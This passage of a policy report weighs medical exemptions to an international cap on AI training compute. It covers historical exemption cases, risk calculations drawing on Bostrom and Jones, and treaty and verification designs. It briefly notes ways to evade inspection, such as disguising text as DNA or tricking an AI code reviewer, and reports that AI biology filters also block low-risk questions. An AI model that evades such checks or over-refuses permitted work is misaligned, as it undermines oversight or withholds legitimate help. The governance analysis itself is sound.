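| Smallpox virus | World Health Assembly | two sites | need for research, reviewed periodically | 1993, then postponed | still in place |
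| US pathogen research, 2014–2017 | head of the funding agency | none | not in the exception | end of the pause | 10 of 21 projects funded |
| Embryo research in Britain | national regulator | 14 days per embryo | yes, embryos must be necessary | none | number held, purposes widened |

The whaling exemption is the clearest failure, and it had every weakness in the table. The government that wanted the exemption granted it, with no limit on quantity, no test for alternatives and no end date. The DDT exemption also lacks a quantity limit and an end date, but DDT use has fallen, perhaps because no country wants more than it needs. The two exemptions that ended both had a test for alternatives and required regular approval from someone other than the user.

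Fixed numerical limits have worked well, but neither the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals nor the 14-day limit on embryo research has yet faced strong commercial pressure.

### The limits of these comparisons

Nine cases are too few to estimate how often exemptions fail. If whaling, peaceful explosions, smallpox and the pathogen pause count as failures, the rate is four out of nine, or 44%. Even if the nine cases were a random sample of all exemptions, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. The count is also open to dispute, since someone who thinks the smallpox research was worth the delay would call that case a success.

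The sample isn't random either. These exemptions are well known because a court ruled on them, diplomats argued about them, or a treaty secretariat kept good records. Historians would rarely study an exemption that expired quietly or one that users abused unnoticed. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

The cases also differ in many ways at once. The inhaler exemption needed approval from other countries and had a binding test for alternatives, and companies could profit from a substitute. The only check on research whaling was a scientific committee that could comment on permits but not refuse them. With so few cases, a regulator cannot work out how much each feature contributed to the outcome. A feature that worked in one treaty is worth copying when there is a clear reason it worked, as with the cap on extensions for uranium exports.

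These cases differ most from AI in the kind of harm involved. Each additional whale killed or tonne of CFCs released did a little more damage, and the total grew slowly enough for people to respond. The court ruled against Japan 27 years after its research whaling in the Antarctic began, and there were still whales to protect. The hospitals could finish training their tuberculosis model in about three months, and a ruling made after a permanent loss of control over AI would come too late to help.

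Smallpox and altered flu viruses are closer to the danger people fear from AI, because a single escape could be catastrophic. But a record without disasters is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the smallpox stocks had a 1% chance of causing an outbreak each year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would still be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

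## Weighing lives saved against the risk of catastrophe

A regulator can compare the two sides of the decision by counting expected deaths on each. On the simplest test, an exemption is worth granting if

Expected lives saved > (direct risk + erosion risk) × lives lost in a catastrophe

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, and the regulator counts only people now alive, the death toll would be 8.2 billion. Dividing the lives saved by 8.2 billion gives the break-even risk, the most added risk of catastrophe that the benefit can justify. The 3,000 lives saved in the first worked example of a health benefit justify an added risk of at most 3.7 in 10 million. A project that saves a million lives justifies at most about 1.2 in 10,000.

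For comparison, about 170,000 people die every day, so an average person has roughly a 1 in 48,000 chance of dying on any given day. That person faces a 3.7 in 10 million risk of death every 25 minutes.

No safety test can measure a direct risk that low. The regulator would have to infer the risk from what a model cannot do, which is possible for a DNA model but not for a general-purpose one.

### The cost of weakening the limit

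Erosion risk is the extinction risk that the limit removes, multiplied by the amount the exemption raises the chance that the limit collapses. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% without the limit and 5% with it, so the limit removes 5 percentage points. If an exemption raises the chance of collapse by 0.1 percentage points, it raises the chance of extinction by 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the expected loss is 0.00005 × 8.2 billion = 410,000 lives, about 137 times the 3,000 lives the project would save.

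To break even, that project could raise the chance of collapse by no more than about 7 in a million. A project that saves a million lives could raise it by 0.24 points. The table gives the expected cost in lives for other values:

| Extinction risk the limit removes | Exemption adds 0.001 point to the chance of collapse | Adds 0.01 point | Adds 0.1 point | Adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point | 82 | 820 | 8,200 | 164,000 |
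| 1 point | 820 | 8,200 | 82,000 | 1.6 million |
| 5 points | 4,100 | 41,000 | 410,000 | 8.2 million |
| 20 points | 16,400 | 164,000 | 1.6 million | 33 million |

The 3,000-life project passes in only three of these 16 cases, even if its direct risk is zero.

However, refusing an exemption can also weaken the limit. If refusal raises the chance that the limit collapses by 0.1 percentage points more than approval does, granting the exemption saves 410,000 lives on average, not counting the medical benefit. For most projects, the effect on the limit matters far more than the medical benefit, and the regulator may not know whether that effect is good or bad.

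### Which numbers are guesses

The world's population is known, and a reviewer can check much of the benefit estimate against death records and drug approval rates. But nobody has data on the chance of extinction with or without a limit, and informed people's estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty. Any figure for how an exemption would affect the cap is also a guess. A tenfold error in either number makes the result wrong by a factor of ten.

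The regulator also has to decide what to count. The average person has about 40 years left. If the patients saved would each live another 20 years, counting life-years instead of lives halves the break-even risk, from 3.7 to 1.8 in 10 million. A loss of control over AI might also kill only some people. If it killed a quarter of humanity, the expected number of deaths would fall by three quarters, but a count of deaths leaves out the possibility that the survivors might permanently lose any say over their future.

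The limit might also collapse for reasons unrelated to medicine, so the regulator should count only the risk of collapse that the exemption adds.

### Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Several researchers have made similar calculations for AI as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the danger of human extinction, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that people now alive may gain from taking a large risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive will otherwise die within decades.

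The argument starts from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

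(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

It makes more sense to ask when to launch, because safety research reduces the risk over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). The risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r. If people launch after t years, their expected remaining life is

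E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the number in square brackets is 1 or less. For example, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. With a starting risk of 20%, the number in brackets is 1.07 and the best delay is eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%.

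| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31 years come from the formula. Bostrom's own table repeats the 14 years from the column beside it, apparently by mistake.)

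Long delays are best only when the danger is high and research is fairly slow. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, most people now alive would die before it helped them.

These results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount each later year by 3%, the 40-year life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18 years and the 1,400-year life is worth 33. Under Bostrom's formulas, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. That threshold rises to 72% if life after the launch is also twice as good, but falls to 61% if people also value each extra year less the more years they have.

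A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, that system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research cuts it by 5% a year until then. The best pause between finishing the system and launching it is 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice is to build the system quickly and then take more time before launch, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk in this scenario is unknown, periodic safety tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

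Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, if a pause exempts national security work, AI development may move from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and more attention to destructive uses.

### Jones's calculation of growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extinction against economic growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that advanced AI makes people richer at a rate g for as long as they use it, but carries a chance δ of extinction each year. People should keep using it until

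v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and people should use it until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, and they should not use it at all.

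How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises slowly. People should then use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being can't exceed a fixed limit, however rich people get. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

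Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI may also reduce deaths from disease. When γ is 2, well-being over time is proportional to

7/(d + m) − 1/(d + m + g)

where d is a discount rate of 1% and m is the yearly death rate. Without AI, the death rate is 1% and growth is 2%, so the total is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total is 341.7, and people should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the total is 458 and the acceptable risk is 29%.

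| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For the two higher values of γ, even unlimited wealth justifies little extinction risk, but longer lives justify a great deal of it. Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk, while additional wealth matters less as people get richer.

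Jones acknowledges leaving out safety research, which might make it better to wait. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to examine pauses, and an August 2025 correction found that pausing can be the best choice under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to continue anything, so they would accept less risk than these figures suggest.

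### The dispute over delay

Critics object most to Bostrom's decision to count only the length and quality of existing people's lives. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

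Bostrom doesn't endorse this view of ethics overall or claim that it is correct, but he replied that it could be part of a better view and that it is worth knowing what each part implies. He also argued that governments act mostly for people now alive, since they spend far more on those people than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are no future people.

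In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Bostrom's disclaimers inadequate and fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which also produced the strictest of the draft caps, expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the argument that superintelligence is worth building to cure disease. It recommends that people who hope AI will save them from death have their brains preserved instead, arguing that this offers better odds and endangers nobody else. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so the recommendation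 makes sense only for someone who thinks the odds with superintelligence are extremely poor.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) accepts that delay would harm people alive today but thinks a wiser civilization would still show considerable restraint. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He particularly wants governments to be able to slow AI down if stronger evidence of danger appears, which he calls "building the brakes". His main worries are practical ones, that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that secret research on algorithms is hard to detect.

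Amodei shares the worry about authoritarian governments. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as opposing a pause partly for that reason and partly because AI has great benefits and can, in his view, be built safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei supports a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

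Andrea Miotti, lead author of *A Narrow Path*, urges governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to ban superintelligent AI immediately rather than wait for "another warning shot". Such a ban need not restrict much medicine, since today's biomedical models fall far below the cap in *A Narrow Path*.

### What this implies for one exemption

An applicant cannot use Bostrom's 97% threshold. It assumes that everyone gains more than a thousand years of life, whereas the project in the first example would save 3,000 people. If each of them lived another 30 years, they would gain 90,000 years in total, or about six minutes for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Putting six minutes into Bostrom's formula in place of the extra 1,360 years gives a threshold of 2.7 in 10 million, so by his method a narrow medical project can justify almost no risk of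 extinction.

Jones's 29% does not apply here either, because it assumes that AI permanently halves everyone's death rate. About 62 million people die each year. Saving 3,000 of them would reduce deaths by 0.005%, and only for one year.

The two papers do affect the case for the limit itself. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, cutting the risk of a launch from 10% to 5% justifies a delay of only about two years, because about 5% of people would die in that time. Someone who accepts those assumptions should conclude that a limit lasting decades does more harm than good, and should ask for a shorter limit rather than an exemption. They should also see the collapse of such a limit as a gain, so an exemption that eroded it would have a further benefit. A regulator who refuses exemptions to protect the limit is therefore assuming that the limit does more good than harm.

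Bostrom also gives a reason to favor exemptions for narrow models. If specialized AI greatly reduced deaths from disease and aging, people would lose less by waiting longer for superintelligence. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch of superintelligence. One new drug would not noticeably change the length of the best pause. But if medical progress continued under the limit, fewer people would have a reason to want the limit lifted.

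### Future generations and discounting

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. This implies that at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. With that number in the formula, the 3,000-life project justifies a risk of only 3 in 10 trillion.

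At that scale, the medical benefit hardly affects the decision. The regulator should refuse any exemption that makes extinction even slightly more likely. It should also approve any exemption that makes extinction less likely, even if the project itself saves no lives, for instance because the exemption maintains public support for the cap.

Counting future people does not always lead to extreme caution, because other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, also threaten them, and safe superintelligence might reduce those dangers. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the risk from AI against such dangers and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

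Some philosophers deny that failing to create someone is a loss, since no one exists to suffer it. Those who hold this view can still give weight to the wishes of living people, many of whom care about what happens after they die.

Discounting future lives can have almost the same effect as ignoring them. Suppose 130 million people are born every year forever, and the regulator discounts later lives by 3% a year. All those future lives then count as much as 4.3 billion present ones (130 million ÷ 0.03). The total at stake rises from 8.2 to 12.5 billion, and the break-even risk for saving 3,000 lives falls only to 2.4 in 10 million. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it treats a death as less bad merely for happening later.

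Jones found that discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk of catastrophe, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. If AI brings wealth but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as people give more weight to the future. If AI also halves the death rate, it can exceed 90%, because so many later generations would live longer.

For a single exemption, the timing of harms and benefits within the next few decades matters less. If a drug would save lives 12 years from now and a catastrophe would come in five, a 3% discount rate lowers the break-even risk by about a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much the exemption would erode the rule.

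### Patients with names and victims without them

People give more to save a particular person than to prevent a death among people they can't identify. Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for a sick child's operation but will hardly notice if hospitals decline for lack of tax money and more people die. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen later called the urge to save identifiable people the "rule of rescue".

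Some philosophers, among them T. M. Scanlon, hold a view that supports this urge: we should compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. A patient with untreatable tuberculosis faces near-certain death. If the exemption adds 1 in 20,000 to the chance of extinction, each other person's added risk of dying is about what they face over two and a half ordinary days. Compared one to one, the patient has a much stronger claim.

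But the same comparison would justify further exemptions. Twenty such exemptions would add about 1 in 1,000 to the chance that everyone dies, including the patients they were meant to help.

The distinction between identifiable and anonymous victims also fits medical AI poorly. A drug from a model that the hospitals have not yet trained would take ten years or more to arrive, and nobody knows who will have the disease then. Most of the patients it would save are as anonymous as the victims of a catastrophe. A campaign may feature a child who is ill today, but the drug would probably arrive too late to help that child. The regulator should ask how soon a treatment could reach patients before giving extra weight to the people featured in a campaign.

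### Consent

A patient can accept the risk of surgery, but an exempted model may endanger people who never agreed to the risk and will not benefit from the model. Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and even he thinks that may be too much. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to their book that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

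Governments could vote on behalf of their citizens on whether to exempt a tuberculosis model, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did on inhalers, since a world referendum would be absurd. This would give people who bear the risk some say. It works less well for patients, who did not consent to the limit and are a minority everywhere. About 10 million people a year fall ill with tuberculosis, roughly one in 800, so a majority could easily overlook them.

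### Rich and poor patients

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than others do, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Some ethicists would also give these people's interests extra weight because they are worse off, and Bostrom sees this as a reason to develop superintelligence faster.

Jones's first calculation leads to a similar result. If γ is 2, the value of a year of life relative to consumption is 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. For a person at the average, AI that delivers 10% growth justifies a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. The maximum is 4% for a person at half the average and 0.8% for a person at twice the average. A limit on AI may therefore suit rich people better than poor ones.

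A regulator could give more weight to poor patients when deciding on exemptions. If each of their lives counts double, the break-even risk for the project expected to save 3,000 lives rises from 3.7 to 7.3 in 10 million. But most of the people a catastrophe would kill are also poor by American standards, so much of the extra weight would apply to them too. Extra weight is more useful for choosing between applicants. If the regulator can allow only one run, it could reasonably prefer a tuberculosis model to one for a disease of wealthy countries, even if both are expected to save the same number of lives.

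The poor benefit only if they get the drug, and an exemption may impose risk on everyone for a treatment that most patients will not be able to afford for 20 years. A commitment to sell the drug cheaply would make the exemption fairer and save more lives.

Some people think a person who dies at 30 loses more than one who dies at 80, because the older person has already had a full life. On that view, a treatment for a disease that kills young adults deserves priority, but a catastrophe is also especially bad because it would kill every child. Bostrom rejects the idea that years beyond 70 add little, at least if AI could restore people's health.

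### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

All these calculations require probabilities that nobody can justify with data. An average over several guesses may also depend almost entirely on the worst one. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that an exemption would not affect the limit, but sees a 10% chance of it raising the risk of collapse by one point. The average increase is 0.1 point, which gives the same 410,000 lives as before. An exemption can therefore be far too dangerous even if it is probably harmless.

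Choosing the option with the least bad worst case does not settle whether to grant an exemption, because the worst case is extinction either way. Granting it could start a series of exemptions that destroys the limit, and refusing it could cause a public revolt against the limit.

Another response is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. This suits the direct risk of a model, since the developer chose to build it and can pay for tests. It works less well for erosion of the rule, because a developer can't prove how governments will behave. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the principle because inaction carries risks too, so applying them consistently would forbid both acting and not acting.

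Expected value has the opposite weakness because it gives too much weight to speculation. A one-in-a-million risk of human extinction equals 8,200 expected deaths, so anyone who can describe a disaster with that probability can outweigh the project that would save 3,000 lives. The applicant can respond with an equally speculative story in which the model leads to a cure for cancer. The regulator should ignore both stories, as it would a bare slippery-slope warning, unless someone can explain the steps leading to the outcome.

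Officials could also start from the break-even figure and ask whether they believe the 3,000-life project would raise the chance of collapse by less than 7 in a million, instead of estimating its erosion risk directly. Hardly anyone could believe this of an exemption granted under pressure. It is more plausible for a model that the original treaty already exempts.

It may be worth waiting for better evidence, because a regulator can approve a project later but cannot undo a catastrophe. How many lives would be lost by waiting depends on the project. In the 3,000-life example, the exemption brought a treatment forward by only six months, so a year's wait would lose the whole benefit. In the example where the next successful drug was five years away, the exemption saved 6,000 lives, and a year's wait would lose about 1,200 of them. The wait is worth that loss if a year of evidence has even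 a small chance of preventing an exemption that would lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

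## Designing and supervising a conditional exemption

A regulator considering a medical exemption must choose what kind to grant. A treaty could exempt a whole class of models, officials could approve projects one at a time, or governments could confine all otherwise forbidden training to a single international facility. If a suitable model already exists, giving vetted researchers access to it may help patients sooner than training a new one.

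### Six forms of exemption

| Form | What it permits | Who decides | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exemption | every run in a defined class, such as protein models | the treaty's drafters, once | clear and cheap to apply | developers relabel other models to qualify |
| Higher cap for narrow models | runs in that class up to a second limit | the treaty's drafters, once | keeps a numerical limit | developers hide general data in the training set |
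| Case-by-case approval | one named run | a regulator or member governments | reviewers examine the actual model | pressure and precedent loosen the review |
| International facility | forbidden runs at one site | the governments that run it | only one place to guard and inspect | one theft or mistake affects everyone |
| Vetted access | use of a finished model | a company or regulator | needs no new training run | approved users misuse the model or share it |
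| Emergency exemption | a quick run, or wider use of a model, in an epidemic | a named official | saves time when delay kills | officials skip the review and the emergency never ends |

The categorical exemption and the higher cap both require a definition of which models qualify, but only the higher cap limits their size. If a treaty exempted all models trained on biological sequences, a developer could legally train a DNA model a thousand times larger than Evo 2, and nobody knows what such a model could do. If the MIRI cap instead stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP for most models and rose to 10²⁵ for those trained only on biological sequences, the hospitals could train their tuberculosis model as long as they left out the case notes.

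Inspectors would have to check what a model was trained on before the final run, as well as the data in that run. A developer could take a finished language model and train it further on genomes, and the model would keep its language abilities. The clause should therefore require training to start from random parameters or from another model that qualifies. A developer could also disguise a large collection of ordinary text as DNA by encoding each byte as four DNA letters. Inspectors could catch this by comparing samples of the data with known genomes.

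### The medical clause in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the treaty's technical body authorize "specific carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. In the version published by Scher and colleagues, the body's director-general must consider the activity safe, and every member of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, has a veto.

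Article IV of a different version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds vote of the council. With two members, both versions let either one block an exemption. Under the two-thirds rule, two of three members could approve an exemption over the third's objection, and in a council of nine it would take four to block one. A veto reassures governments that fear a rival will use medicine as cover, but it also lets one government stop a tuberculosis model because of an unrelated trade dispute.

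Under the paper's version, an exemption stands unless a council member objects, so a busy council could let many through, but the website's version requires enough members to vote for it. A regulator worried about eroding the rule should prefer to require a vote, whatever majority it sets.

Inspectors can still stop an approved project at the training site. In the paper's version, any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and the medical clause does not waive this requirement. The website's version is less strict for smaller medical models because it lets a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP go ahead if the authority does not respond within 30 days, although the authority can extend that period any number of times.

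Both versions leave a lot for negotiators to add. They include a safety test, but no test of whether patients would benefit or whether a smaller model would be enough. They set no maximum size and no end date. "Medical technology" could mean a protein model or a general-purpose assistant for nurses, and an exemption could cover one project or the whole field.

The clause also does not mention the separate limit on post-training, so it is unclear whether an exemption could help hospitals that needed to exceed that limit to adapt a finished model.

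Such gaps matter because, under the paper's version, any unauthorized development above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. Other states may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. The presumption would technically cover a medical run that continued for a day after its permission lapsed. An exemption therefore needs exact start and end dates, and an entry in a register that every member can read.

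Article VIII, which restricts research rather than training runs, is less strict on medicine. In the paper's version, it permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery if that research does not advance general abilities toward superintelligence. But any training the research needs is still subject to the cap in Article IV. The hospitals could study how AI might find tuberculosis drugs and train small models to test their ideas. They would need a carve-out under Article IV for a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

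They would also have to use training methods from the approved list. In a post about its thresholds, MIRI explains that the list would contain methods that predate the agreement, because a new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* lacks the sentence that protects medical research. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or efficient, whatever the researcher's purpose. An architecture invented for DNA could be restricted if it also made language models faster to train. The paper's wording is better for medicine, although experts could argue at length about which research advances general abilities.

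### One international facility

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training AI models for everyone except the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an institution that member governments would run together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, expect the consortium's first products to be narrow systems for medical and scientific problems, such as curing cancer or predicting the shapes of proteins, as AlphaFold does. Staff would check the results for safety and then share them with all member countries, since an extra copy costs almost nothing. The consortium would move on to general-purpose systems only if it judged its earlier ones safe enough. The site would have no internet connection, and its scientists would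 face background checks, the threat of prison for leaks, and a ban on similar work after they left.

The hospitals would send their genomes to this facility and receive drug designs in return. They would never hold the model's parameters or own chips they could later use for something else, and rival governments would have only one site to watch. But every medical project in the world would wait in the same queue. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralization could slow innovation, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. In some versions of the plan, outside researchers could also use the consortium's computers remotely.

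Critics of any such exception reply that a guarded building does not make training safe if nobody knows how to control the resulting AI. They argue that the consortium should not do a run above the cap if it might be dangerous, and that if such a run is clearly safe, countries will want to do it for their own important projects. They also think a ban without exceptions is easier to defend in public, because nobody has to explain why one group may take a risk that everyone else must avoid.

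This objection is very strong against general-purpose models, since a system that could outwit its operators would be dangerous wherever it was housed, but it is weaker against narrow models. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP also forbids runs that are probably harmless, such as a somewhat larger Evo 2. For these runs, a shared facility reduces theft and suspicion whether or not anyone can control superintelligence. However, MAGIC would later build general-purpose AI at the same site, so each medical success would bring chips, staff and public support for that stage. A facility whose charter limited it to narrow models would avoid this problem.

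The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves out the consortium. It would ban developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exception for medicine. An international agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. If governments adopted this text today, biologists would have to stop using Evo 2.

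### Vetted access to finished models

AI companies already restrict some of their models' biological capabilities to scientists they have vetted. No cap requires this, but their programs are the best evidence of how restricted access works in practice.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to selected customers in April 2026. It opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). To qualify, an organization must work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

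Scientists can apply separately for wider use of OpenAI's ordinary models. Applicants give details of their organization and its planned uses through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers select institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls.

Anthropic has been stricter with its Claude Fable models, which block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* limits biologists and chemists to the company's Opus models for now. Anthropic is setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and the first participants have enrolled. Some projects that apply for Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* may also get exemptions from the filters that block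 biological requests.

These filters are imprecise. In August, The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and that Anthropic's safety margin also blocked some low-risk questions. Anthropic argues that people can disguise a dangerous request as ordinary research. A regulator would have the same difficulty judging how people use an exempted medical model.

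Access can also end suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. A laboratory that relied on either model would have needed a substitute immediately, even though the government later lifted the ban.

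Vetting users reduces misuse, but it cannot prevent a loss of control, because someone has to train the powerful model before anyone can restrict access to it. Under a cap, vetted access removes the need for an exemption only if a suitable model already exists. Vetted access is also useful after the regulator grants an exemption, because 20 hospital groups can share one exempted model, which sets one precedent instead of 20.

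### Emergencies

An epidemic may leave no time for a full review. In the MIRI draft, the director-general can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council extends it. This power is probably meant for lowering the thresholds, but the wording also allows raising them. A developer with 3,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and the model would still exist after the change expired.

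Training a new model during an outbreak may not save much time, since most of the wait for Covid-19 vaccines was for testing and manufacture. It would be safer to train the model beforehand under ordinary review, restrict access to it, and use emergency powers only to admit more users. OpenAI already does something similar by giving vetted developers access to GPT-Rosalind so that they can build tools for pandemic preparedness (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*).

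An emergency clause should name the body that declares the emergency, preferably one that cannot grant exemptions itself, and should expire automatically. Otherwise, officials can stretch the meaning of "urgent", as they may have done when they let nearly half of the projects covered by the American pause on pathogen research continue.

### The application and the burden of proof

An application for an exemption should describe a single training run precisely. Scher and colleagues require developers to hand over all training code, give supervised access to all training data, and estimate the total FLOP. They count the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, so a developer cannot lower the count by using less precise arithmetic. A medical applicant should also name the task that models within the legal limit fail, show how it calculated the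 benefit, and list the chips it will use.

Miotti wants developers to prove that a system is safe, and criticizes AI companies' voluntary policies, which let work continue until testers find a danger. The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, because a voluntary policy of this kind allows the model and Miotti's rule forbids it.

The developer of a DNA model can offer some evidence that it is safe by pointing to the limits of its data. Nobody knows how to provide equally good evidence for a very capable general-purpose model, so requiring applicants to show that their models are safe would exclude most of these models without a separate rule. The regulator, not the applicant, should estimate the risk that an exemption would erode the general limit on AI development.

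One panel should judge safety and another the health benefit, so that sympathy for patients does not influence the safety decision. Neither panel should depend on the applicant for money. A second safety review helps only if it is independent of the first. If two teams each miss one dangerous project in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 25 gets past both. If both teams rely on tests the developer supplied, they may miss the same projects, and almost one in five could still get through.

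### Checking the code, the data and the run

Before training starts, reviewers should approve the code and keep a sealed copy for comparison. The MIRI draft lets officials approve a set of small changes in advance, and developers must report each change they make. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that AI could screen code for forbidden methods and report only violations, which would protect the developer's secrets. Inspectors would still have to check that all code went through the screening and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

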